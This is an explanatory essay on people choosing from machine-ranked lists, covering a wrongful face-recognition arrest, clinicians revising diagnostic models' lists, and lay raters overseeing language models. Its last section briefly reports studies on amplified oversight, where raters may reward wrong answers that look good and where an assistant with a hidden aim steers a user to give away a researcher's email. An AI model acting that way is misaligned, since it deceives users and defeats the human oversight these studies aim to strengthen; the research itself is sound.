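Michigan State Police used a frame from the shop's surveillance video to search about 49 million photographs, mostly from driving licences and arrests. The thief's cap hid his forehead, and King estimates that his face measured about 43 by 44 pixels in the frame. Two programs from different companies each returned 243 candidates, the number they always return if they return any. An FBI program that searched a separate database returned none. Williams was ninth on one list, with a photograph from an expired licence, and was not on the other. His current licence photograph was also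 in the database but was on neither list.

The analyst, Jennifer Coulson, described her choice in the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published. She knew that the most similar faces came first, but she did not look at the score below each photograph. With a poor image she usually compares the first 150 or so candidates, but she could not remember how many she had compared this time. She knew that Williams was missing from the second list and did nothing about it. She chose him for features such as the shape of his nostrils and the thickness of his lips. Her notes cover 13 features, only five of which were unobstructed.

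A senior colleague approved the choice four minutes after receiving it. She saw Williams's photograph beside the thief's but did not see either list. The report sent to Detroit stated in capital letters that it was not a positive identification. Detectives nevertheless put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six without investigating further, and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the same video. The contractor picked Williams. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* quotes the prosecutor's later apology for bringing the case.

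Anchoring on the top choice cannot explain this error, because Coulson passed over eight higher-ranked candidates. A likelier explanation is that the thief was not on the list, and King points out that nothing guaranteed he was in the database. Three people in turn agreed that Williams looked like the thief, but the software had listed him because of that resemblance. None of them had information from outside the video, such as where Williams was on the day of the theft, so detectives who counted the line-up as new evidence were counting the same resemblance twice.

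### The record of wrongful arrests

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in July for Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, puts the number of known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States at 15. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrongly suggested person from a photo line-up. According to the complaint, this mistake is likely because police fill the other places in a line-up with people who resemble the suspect. If the suspect is a look-alike from a search, he resembles the culprit more closely than they do, so a witness who remembers the culprit well will tend to choose him.

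The claims in Dillon's case are still allegations. He lived more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach, where a man had tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's, and says he had never been to the city. According to the complaint, the officer knew that the suspect was reportedly a regular customer and that licence-plate readers had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident, but left both out of the warrant application.

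The complaint lists seven other cases that became public between January 2025 and June 2026:

| Person | Place of the investigation | Arrest | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | August 2021 | January 2025 |
| Trevis Williams | New York | April 2025 | August 2025 |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix | October 2024 | January 2026 |
| Beau Burgess | Orlando | August 2025 | February 2026 |
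| Angela Lipps | Fargo | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Kimberlee Williams | Maryland | June 2021 | April 2026 |
| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville | Not stated | June 2026 |

Richardson spent nearly three months in jail. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler count Kimberlee Williams as the fourteenth known case. She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. Her case took almost five years to become public, so other arrests from recent years may still come to light. We can't calculate an error rate from the 15 cases without knowing how many searches led to arrests and how many of those arrests were correct.

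The errors also seem to fall unevenly. King reports that all five wrongful arrests known by May 2023 were of Black men. He also cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Stewart and Kukucka suggest that the most cautious system would shuffle the candidates and hide the scores, as some fingerprint examiners have proposed for AFIS. The evidence for shuffling is poor. In one of Dror and Wertheim's experiments, scrambling the order increased missed matches and was associated with more false identifications on lists of 10, though not on lists of 20. In the other, it made no clear difference to missed matches. Most true matches that AFIS finds are at the top of its list, so shuffling discards useful information and may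 spread an examiner's attention over unlikely candidates. Dror and Wertheim say it is far from clear that shuffling is warranted. Shuffling would be easier to defend on a short list that the examiner has time to study in full.

Hiding the scores would probably do little harm, but there is little evidence that it would prevent wrong picks. Random scores changed how similar the faces looked to Stewart and Kukucka's participants but not whom they picked, and altered scores had no clear overall effect on the fingerprint examiners' misses. A stronger reason to hide scores is that people who receive the result later may misread them. The ACLU warns in its complaint that a detective may take "93%" to mean a 93% chance of guilt, when it measures only how alike two images are on one program's scale. As a compromise, Stewart and Kukucka suggest that examiners record a decision before they see the score.

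Software can make better use of the scores by withholding weak candidates. Michigan's system was set to fill its lists however low the scores were. A minimum score would let the software return an empty list, though each program needs its own minimum because scores aren't comparable across programs. King also recommends rejecting images that are too small or dark to search, and he thinks the FBI program may have returned nothing because the image was so poor. Both measures would lose some true matches.

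People choosing from a candidate list need a "none of these" option, but it isn't enough to prevent errors. Participants in White and colleagues' study had the option and still often picked a wrong face. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, 74% and 57% picked innocent people despite having it. Neither study compared lists with and without the option, so they don't show how many errors it prevents. Research on eyewitnesses suggests that it helps to remind people that the culprit may be absent and to show the faces one at a time.

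Another idea from eyewitness line-ups is to include people who are known to be innocent. In an ordinary candidate list, any choice can look like a success because nobody knows which candidates are wrong. If an agency added similar faces of people who had died before the crime, it could identify some wrong picks and estimate how often each examiner makes them. This would make the list longer, and Stewart and Kukucka propose it but don't report testing it.

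A second examiner can help only if the second judgement is independent. In Williams's case it was not, because the reviewer knew whom her colleague had chosen and could not see the other candidates. Stewart and Kukucka recommend a qualified second examiner who does not know the first one's decision. Even then, both examiners may choose the same look-alike, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct match than it seems.

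Software can also provide a second opinion. ID Tech Wire's *Facial Recognition Most Effective When Humans and Machines Put Their Heads Together* (2018) reports on a study of 184 people and four programs, in which an expert and a program together judged whether two photographs matched better than two experts did. According to Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), one examiner combined with the best program made no errors. However, the researchers supplied those pairs of photographs. In a database search, the program has already selected the candidate for looking similar, so its judgment that the faces match adds nothing new. A different program might add something, as Michigan's second list could have done. But that program was several years older, and King doubts that it could handle so poor an image.

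Selecting and training staff carefully may help more than rearranging the list. In White and colleagues' test, specialist examiners outperformed ordinary reviewers by about 21 percentage points. White and colleagues recommend testing people on realistic lists before giving them the job. But Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report which found that untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 face searches, and that only 5% of the FBI agents who used the technology had completed formal training.

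### What the rules require

American rules mostly govern what police may do with a name after a search. In 2017, the US Department of Justice published a template policy that agencies can adopt. The template, which King quotes, treats a search result as an investigative lead that does not establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Jacksonville Beach had a similar written policy when its officers arrested Dillon, but according to the complaint, that policy did not set a minimum image quality or specify what other evidence officers needed before asking for a warrant.

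Detroit went further when it settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Gander Newsroom reports that Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face-search result or a photo line-up that came from one. According to the ACLU's complaint, Indiana also forbids arrests based only on a search followed by a line-up. The complaint lists at least 20 jurisdictions that ban police use of the technology altogether, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, and four states that restrict it: Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana.

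The rules in Detroit and Indiana address the error in Williams's case most directly, because they require police to find evidence that does not depend on how someone looks. A bus ticket or a phone record can clear a look-alike whom every examiner would have picked. But they do not make the examiner's choice more accurate, and an innocent person may still face questioning or a home search before the evidence clears them.

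## Medical diagnosis: clinicians working from a model's ranked list

A *differential diagnosis* is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually with the most likely first. Researchers grade these lists by *top-k accuracy*, the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the first k entries. Top-1 accuracy is how often the model's first choice is right, and top-10 accuracy is how often its first ten entries include the right diagnosis.

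Doctors have more freedom than an examiner choosing from a page of faces, because they can add a disease the software missed or order a test to decide between two candidates. A list with the right disease in fourth place can therefore still lead to the right treatment.

### A trial on 302 difficult cases

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues tested how much a model's list helps with hard cases. They used 302 case reports published as diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2013 and 2023. Their model, AMIE, was a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra medical training. It is now several generations old, since the preprint appeared in 2023.

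Two American internists of similar experience read each case, with the diagnosis removed. Each first wrote a list of three to ten possible diagnoses without help. Both then revised their lists with access to search engines and medical reference works. One of them, chosen at random, could also question AMIE, starting with a request for the ten most likely diagnoses. Specialists who knew the true diagnosis then graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

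| Source of the list | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Clinicians with AMIE did better than clinicians with search, but worse than AMIE alone. AMIE's longer lists don't explain the gap, because its accuracy was still 59.4% when the researchers cut each list to the length of the clinician's. The clinicians had the advantage of seeing the figures and tables in each report, while AMIE got only the text. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain the gap. According to the preprint, AMIE did about as well on reports from 2022 and 2023, which did not overlap with its training data, as on older ones.

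AMIE mainly helped clinicians think of more diseases. Compared with search, it added seven percentage points to top-10 accuracy but only one to top-1 accuracy.

### Right diagnoses that clinicians dropped or ignored

McDuff and colleagues report how many lists gained or lost the right diagnosis during revision, and the remaining counts follow from the final scores:

| Lists containing the right diagnosis | With search | With AMIE |
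|---|---|---|
| Before help | 109 | 94 |
| Gained it | 37 | 73 |
| Lost it | 12 | 11 |
| After help | 134 | 156 |

The AMIE group happened to score lower than the search group before getting any help (31.1% against 36.1%, a gap of 15 cases), so comparing only the final lists understates how much AMIE helped. The paper's abstract compares clinicians who used AMIE with the search group's unaided score instead of their own.

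When clinicians already had the right diagnosis, they dropped it in 12% of cases after using AMIE and in 11% after using search. These rates are so similar that the losses probably come from revising a list at all, rather than from anything particular to AMIE.

Clinicians more often left out a correct diagnosis that AMIE could offer. AMIE's own lists contained the correct diagnosis in 177 cases and the clinicians' final lists in 156, so clinicians left out a correct diagnosis that AMIE listed in at least 21 cases. The number is higher if clinicians found some diagnoses that AMIE missed. This count assumes that AMIE gave clinicians the same list in conversation as it gave the graders, which may not always be true.

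McDuff and colleagues suggest that clinicians did worse than AMIE partly because they filtered out suggestions they thought wrong or irrelevant. If they had filtered skilfully, the specialists should have rated their lists more appropriate than AMIE's, but the clinicians' lists averaged 4.06 out of 5 and AMIE's averaged 4.34. The researchers' other explanation, that clinicians were anchored to the list they had written first, fits these ratings better.

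By the accuracy formula, clinicians could match the accuracy of AMIE's first choice fairly easily. That choice was wrong in 71% of cases, and the right diagnosis was lower on the list about as often as it was first. A clinician who found 30% of those lower-ranked diagnoses would have matched AMIE by keeping only about 70% of its right first choices. The clinicians still scored four percentage points below AMIE, so they introduced about 12 more errors than they corrected. A difference that small could be due to chance, but it isn't evidence that they improved on AMIE's first choice.

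### Skin lesions: who gains and who is misled

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 people, more than half of them dermatologists, to diagnose photographs of pigmented skin lesions. Only seven diagnoses were possible, and an image classifier gave a probability for each. Coverage was therefore 100%, so people could err only by choosing the wrong diagnosis from the list, not because the right one was missing.

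Seeing the probabilities raised people's accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, slightly below the classifier's own average of 77.7% over the seven diagnoses. In simulated groups, people's pooled answers, combined with the classifier's probabilities, were right 81.0% of the time. The paper's summary states that AI support beats both physicians and AI alone, but the evidence supports this only for the simulated groups, not for one doctor with one classifier.

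The least experienced people gained the most. They changed 26% of their initial diagnoses, while experts changed 15%, and they tended to accept a contradicting suggestion even when they had been confident. Experts gained 13 points on cases where they were unsure and nothing on cases where they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues infer that confident experts should ignore the classifier. This inference is reasonable for this task, although they measured confidence only indirectly, by how quickly people answered.

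When people changed their minds, they nearly always switched to the classifier's top choice. They mostly held out against it when the classifier ranked their own diagnosis second or third. (Fingerprint examiners, by contrast, missed matches about equally often wherever the match stood on the list.)

Relying on the model's top choice makes people do worse when that choice is wrong. In a second experiment with 155 people, the researchers took images that the classifier had diagnosed correctly and moved its highest probability to a random wrong diagnosis. The median effect of seeing the probabilities changed from a gain of 9.5 points to a loss of 6.3 points. People at every level of experience, including experts, did worse than they had unaided.

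Those errors were artificial, but real classifiers also fail on unfamiliar images. The same classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 53.9% on photographs patients took themselves, which included poor images and kinds of lesion absent from its training data. People who had learned to trust it on clinic photographs would have had good reason to trust it less on these.

The format of the help mattered too. Neither a single probability that the lesion was malignant nor a set of similar images with known diagnoses improved people's choice among the seven diagnoses. People also took more than three times as long to use the similar images as to use the probabilities.

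### Judging before seeing the model's output

If people are drawn to a model's suggestion, one remedy is to have them commit to an answer before they see it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional judgement, then saw the output and could revise. The radiologists answered a series of yes-or-no questions rather than choosing from a shortlist.

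| Measure | AI alone | Saw AI output at once | Judged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings judged correctly | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Present findings missed | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Reported findings that were really present | 52% | 42% | 39% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist reported | — | 71% | 65% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 93%. The AI's advantage came from raising fewer false alarms than the radiologists. It missed about as many findings as they did.

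Judging before seeing the AI's output reduced radiologists' agreement with it but had little effect on their accuracy. On the findings where experts seldom disagree, radiologists who judged first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%) and less often when it was right (94% versus 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that judging first protects people from bad advice by making them ignore advice in general. The eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional judgements, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI.

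The researchers could also use the display to measure anchoring. A red triangle appeared beside any finding to which the AI gave a confidence of at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who judged the X-rays before seeing the output reported 25% and 40%. They hardly revised their judgments afterward, so the triangle can't explain much of their increase. Part of the first group's larger increase therefore probably also reflects real differences between the X-rays. The rest looks like anchoring. It was weak for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully.

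Judging first did not take longer, but it made the AI seem less useful. Radiologists who judged first found it helpful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. They were also less inclined to ask for a second opinion when they reported something the AI had not flagged.

Clinicians may also have anchored on their own answers in McDuff and colleagues' trial, where each wrote a list before seeing AMIE's. Writing an answer first can lead clinicians to anchor on it instead of on the model's, which is worse when the model is more accurate. A hospital could instead keep the clinician's list and the model's separate and have another doctor settle disagreements.

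### A ranked list or an explanation

A model can also present one diagnosis with its reasoning instead of a list. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared these formats in a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists and 20 published cases. The model was GPT-4, now obsolete, but the question of format applies to newer models too.

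| Help from the model | Accuracy of the model's first answer | Radiologists' gain over no help |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Ranked list of five, each with a short justification | 65% | 2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the last gain was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the list followed a wrong first answer 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was sound, compared with 30% for a wrong answer given with step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets doctors check the answer, while a list of five options looks complete and discourages them from considering others.

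The comparison is biased against the list because its first answer was the least accurate of the three formats. That answer was wrong in only seven cases, so the figures for following wrong answers are based on very few cases. In the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, radiologists with the list scored 96% and those with the reasoning scored 94%. Step-by-step reasoning may therefore owe much of its advantage to the model's answers being more accurate in that format, although the advantage remained in another analysis that adjusted for whether each answer was correct. The model alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

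### Do clinicians still add accuracy?

Other models soon did better than AMIE on this kind of case. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on cases from the same journal series as McDuff and colleagues' trial. The model listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. By the accuracy formula, a doctor who finds 30% of the lower-ranked right diagnoses must keep about 85% of o1-preview's right top choices to match the accuracy of its top choices alone, compared with about 70% for AMIE.

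Newer models are well ahead of unaided doctors on some written tests. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared first diagnoses on primary care cases. Physicians matched the reference diagnosis 57% of the time. Four general-purpose models scored between 66.7% (Gemini) and 78.7% (Kimi), and Doctorina, a specialised medical system, scored 82%. The mathematical model predicts that a person's choice will help only if their accuracy is within a few points of the AI's, and the gap here is much larger.

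A skilled doctor could still do better than either system by choosing between their first diagnoses. Out of 150 cases, only Doctorina was right in 17 and only Kimi in 12. A doctor who always chose correctly would have been right in 135 cases, or 90%. But to beat always following Doctorina, a doctor would need to choose correctly in at least 18 of those 29 cases.

Trials usually find that using a model helps doctors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study published in September 2026, physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. But a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, found almost no benefit. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning,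 and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

Doctors have a poor record of improving on the model. The magazine Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. It attributes this partly to experts' distrust of algorithms. Doctors can also trust a model too much. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports two experiments in which doctors believed an AI's classification of patients over their own evidence.

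These findings are compatible because a doctor can reject good suggestions in some cases and accept bad ones in others, and both lower accuracy. Evidence from written cases indicates that doctors diagnose better with a good model's help but rarely improve on the model's own diagnosis.

### What a clinician learns from the patient

The most serious objection to this evidence is that a written case gives the doctor and the model nearly the same information. In a clinic, the doctor can also see that a patient is frightened, notice a limp or ask another question. What the doctor learns this way could justify overruling a ranking, but a trial that leaves it out can't measure its value. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study had no patient history and only one view of each animal, though they would normally have the history and more than one view.

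Case reports also reflect clinicians' decisions about which questions to ask and which tests to run, and they leave out most of what turned out not to matter. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could write such a concise, complete report when a patient first arrives. The model's score on these cases therefore overstates how well it would do without a clinician to gather the facts.

This is a strong argument for having a clinician collect the information, but a weaker one for letting the clinician overrule the model afterwards, because the clinician can enter many of the extra facts, such as a limp, into the model's input. The case for overruling the model then depends on what doctors notice but don't record or can't put into words.

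Extra information also doesn't guarantee a better decision. The clinicians in McDuff and colleagues' study did worse than AMIE, even though they had figures and tables that it lacked. The emergency doctors in Alur and colleagues' study did worse than the risk score, even though they had information beyond it.

In a small study of real patients, Tschandl and colleagues showed 11 doctors the records of suspicious skin lesions, along with a classifier's probabilities. The same doctors had earlier examined these lesions in person, but the researchers didn't tell them so. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. The doctors also changed seven of 45 decisions about benign lesions from removal to monitoring. The classifier helped even though the doctors had already met the patients, but skin lesions are an easy case for a classifier because so much of the evidence is visible in a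 photograph.

A2 Independent's *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing* describes similar evidence from emergency medicine, an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed experienced doctors at diagnosing real emergency patients. It also says that a correct diagnosis is only half of a doctor's job. That is a good reason to keep doctors, but it doesn't show that they should choose the diagnosis.

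In ordinary practice, clinicians often choose a diagnosis other than the model's first. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reviews a study of 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians could see an AI's list. They chose its top diagnosis in 60.9% of visits, another diagnosis on the list in 23.3%, and one not on the list in 15.8%. These figures measure agreement with the AI, not accuracy, because the study had no independent diagnosis to compare with the clinician's.

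If clinicians have useful knowledge the model lacks, it should show in the roughly 40,000 visits in which they passed over the top diagnosis. Researchers could follow a sample of those patients until a test or the course of the illness settled the diagnosis, and count how often the clinician was right and how often the model was. They could also ask clinicians to record why they overruled the model, and check whether adding that reason to the model's input changes its first choice.

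## Language models: lay people choosing between a model's two likeliest answers

People who judge language models' answers often lack the years of training that a doctor can bring to a model's ranked diagnoses. AI developers train models partly on human ratings, and also employ people to check whether a model's statements are true and its behaviour is safe. If a model outperforms its raters, they may reward answers that look good but are wrong, and training on those ratings will produce more of them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *amplified oversight* for methods in which AI helps people supervise systems that may outperform them.

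One simple method is to show the person more than one of the model's answers, in the hope that they will spot the right one when the model ranks it second.

### Having a right answer and selecting it

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it picks each word at random, according to probabilities it computes. In *repeated sampling*, a developer runs the model many times and collects the answers. Collecting more answers makes it more likely that at least one is right, but the developer still needs a way to select it. A common automatic method is a vote, which returns the most frequent answer.

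Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. Ten samples have a 97% chance of including the right answer (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But a vote among the samples will tend to return the popular wrong answer, and more samples make that more certain. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that, in general, as samples accumulate, coverage (the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples) rises towards the share of problems the model ever gets right, while the vote's accuracy settles at the share on which the model's most common answer is right. In the records of a small and now very old model that had answered 500 mathematics problems 256 times each, they found coverage of 88%, while the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples.

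Newer measurements show the same gap on quite different tasks. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models at locating items on a computer screen. With eight samples, coverage was 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's default answer, but selecting the most central of the eight locations changed accuracy by only −1.4 to +0.3 points. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the selected answer stayed at about 38%.

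Asking for more varied candidates can widen the gap. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) had Google's Gemini Flash predict a particular person's stance on an issue. One method had the model list different stances with a probability for each. The list included the right stance in 73.2% of cases (the method's coverage), but the method selected it in only 34.8% of those. Picking at random from each list of about four stances would have been right in about 25% of them. A method based on agreement selected the right stance in 81% of covered cases, but its coverage was only 33.8%. Multiplying these figures gives low overall accuracies for both methods, about 25% and 27%.

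In a few fields, software can choose among a model's answers, so nobody has to read every candidate. Bay and Yearick name program code that a developer can run against tests, mathematical proofs that a proof assistant can check line by line, and numerical problems with an answer key. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant, and a faulty program can pass its tests. For most questions no such checker exists, so another model or a person has to choose.

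### The two-answer experiment

Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some tested knowledge or reasoning, some asked about a long story, and some showed a conversation and asked whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. The researchers dropped one source because GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 98.3% of that source's questions correctly, which left 1,586 questions for analysis. The model answered each question 20 times and gave a confidence level each time. The researchers took the most common answer as the model's answer and averaged the confidence levels from the runs that gave that answer.

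Xu and colleagues recruited paid participants through the website Prolific. A group of 420 answered the questions "unaided", meaning only that the experiment gave them no suggestions. They could search the web and consult AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. They were used to checking AI output but were not experts in the subjects.

A separate group of 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the 191 questions on which the model was least confident relative to other questions from the same source. They could choose either answer or write their own. The researchers used 69 of these questions to set up their methods and reported results on the other 122.

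| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) | All 122 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People shown two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Model alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

Seeing the model's two likeliest answers raised people's accuracy by about ten points, to roughly the model's own level. Accuracy rose 17.4 points when the model was right (p = 0.006) and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

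Each question had three responses, so the percentages can be converted to counts. Out of 366 responses, people shown two answers corrected the model's error in 56 and introduced an error in 54. Unaided people would have corrected 44 and introduced 78. Seeing two answers therefore helped mainly because people rejected fewer of the model's correct answers. The net gain over the model alone was two responses, which is no evidence of complementarity.

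Xu and colleagues interpret the uneven gains as a sign of over-reliance. When the model was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22.0% of those cases, compared with 28.9% when they rejected the suggestions. A suggestion could be right even on these questions because the model generated its two suggestions separately from its 20 answers. But the difference could also arise if people rejected suggestions mostly on questions they already knew something about. And accuracy on the questions the model got wrong rose, if anything. People found it easier to accept a good suggestion than to recognize a bad one, but the results don't show that the suggestions made them worse at catching errors.

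The suggestions could still mislead people. On 15 questions, both suggestions were wrong and so was the majority answer among people who saw them, although the unaided group's majority answer was right. These questions included tedious tasks, such as working through nested true-or-false expressions, where people could accept a suggestion instead of doing the work. Suggestions helped most when they were easy to check. For example, a reader who had missed a detail in a long story could go back and look for it once a suggested answer pointed to the right passage.

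People also seemed to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct. Donahue and colleagues' model predicts that such anchoring would be harmful, but the evidence that it happened here is thin. It comes from reading through 20 questions on which one suggestion was right but most people did not choose it. The pattern appeared in the seven from two collections of reasoning and science questions. Those people may have been anchored by the order, or they may have found the first explanation more convincing.

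### Why sending uncertain questions to people hardly helped

A system can also divide the questions between the model and unaided people. *Confidence-based routing* uses the model's answer when confidence is above a threshold and a person's answer otherwise. Xu and colleagues tried several versions on 952 test questions, using the majority answer of three people as the human answer. The model alone was right on 68.9% of the questions and people on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over the model alone.

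People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect router would have raised accuracy only to 77.8%. By subtraction, the model was right and people wrong on about 28%. Sending questions to people at random would therefore introduce, on average, about three errors for every one it corrected. Routing helps only if it selects questions on which people correct more errors than they introduce.

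Low confidence did not identify questions that people answered better than the model. The model's confidence was similar on its right and wrong answers in several of the collections, including those on spotting deception. Even where low confidence does pick out the model's errors, people may find the same questions hard. On the 122 low-confidence questions, the model was right 37.7% of the time and the majority of unaided people 35.2%, so sending all of them to people would have lowered accuracy slightly.

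People's errors differed from the model's in recognisable ways. People were good at simple facts they could look up, while the model was better at chaining several facts together. In conversations where an assistant had a hidden aim, people noticed it steering a user towards giving away a researcher's email address, and the model detected suspicious links. This suggests assigning questions to people or the model by the kind of question instead of by confidence. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by many of the same researchers, wrote these patterns into instructions for a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, which used the question alone to select who should answer it. This method scored about one point lower than always using GPT-5.4-mini's own answers, a difference that may be due to chance. The patterns apparently did not carry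 over to the new set of tasks.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. They estimate that if the true gain from routing is 0.4 points, a study of this size had a 5.4% chance of detecting it, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gain. The two-answer results come from 122 questions and 46 people. Specialists might do much better on the science questions. Some of the questions, which came from public tests, may have been in the model's training data. GPT-5-mini was a small model when they tested it, and far stronger ones have since replaced it, so the study can't show whether people would be better or worse at finding a stronger model's errors.

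### Three candidates in random order

The follow-up partly answers that question. Shi and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety. They chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that there would be errors to correct. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Some saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence, which should have removed any effect of the list's order.

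Taking the majority or commonest answer of three people, the results work out as follows:

| Per 1,000 questions | Sonnet's errors corrected | Errors introduced | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet alone | — | — | 653 |
| People unaided | 127 | 155 | 625 |
| People shown up to three candidates | 71 | 107 | 617 |

People who saw the candidates introduced fewer errors than unaided people but also corrected far fewer of Sonnet's. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6%, against 36.7% for unaided people. This is better evidence of over-reliance than Xu and colleagues had, because here the corrections fell. On unsafe plans for a household robot, people's accuracy dropped from 89.7% to 81.2%.

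But the two groups took part in separate studies, and the records do not show that participants were assigned at random. The version of Sonnet that wrote the candidates had no web search, while the version that set the benchmark could search on two of the factual collections. On one of these, people shown the candidates scored 26.3 points lower than unaided people. So some of the overall drop may come from poor candidates or differences between the groups.

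When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong and another answer on its list was right, people rarely chose the right one. Of those who picked an answer from the list, 11% chose the right one when judging whether an AI's message was deceptive, and 16% when judging which of two replies a user had preferred. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

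So shuffling can't have been enough to keep people from following the model, probably because the rationales revealed its preference. In one case, a user had asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and the model preferred a reply with a fuller introduction and conclusion. Its rationale praised that reply and criticised the other for mentioning a film "without prior context". All three people who read the rationale agreed with the model, while all three unaided people chose the other reply, as the original user had. The user had presumably mentioned the film earlier in the conversation, which neither the model nor the participants were shown.

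Routing did no better than before. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing, even picking the best rule for each combination after seeing the results gave an average accuracy 0.3 points below that of the model or the people, whichever was more accurate. A few rules helped. With unaided people and Sonnet, using whichever answer had more agreement raised accuracy on the test questions from 67.0% to 67.9%. A perfect router would have reached 79.1%.

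Gemini was more accurate overall than unaided people, but it corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors than they did on seven of the eight collections. The two models tend to fail on the same questions. A less accurate judge that makes different errors can therefore be more useful for correcting a model, provided there is a way to tell when to follow that judge's choice.

### Fact-checking with evidence instead of verdicts

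Jain and colleagues found a task on which routing did work. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and asked whether each was accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted its evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several unaided people.

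On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the order reversed, with people right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose 62% partly because it gave the best result on these same sentences, which inflates the figure a little, but using a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. Unlike in Xu and colleagues' study, people kept most of their accuracy on the sentences that were hard for the AI. Anyone considering routing could check this first by having people judge a sample of low-confidence cases.

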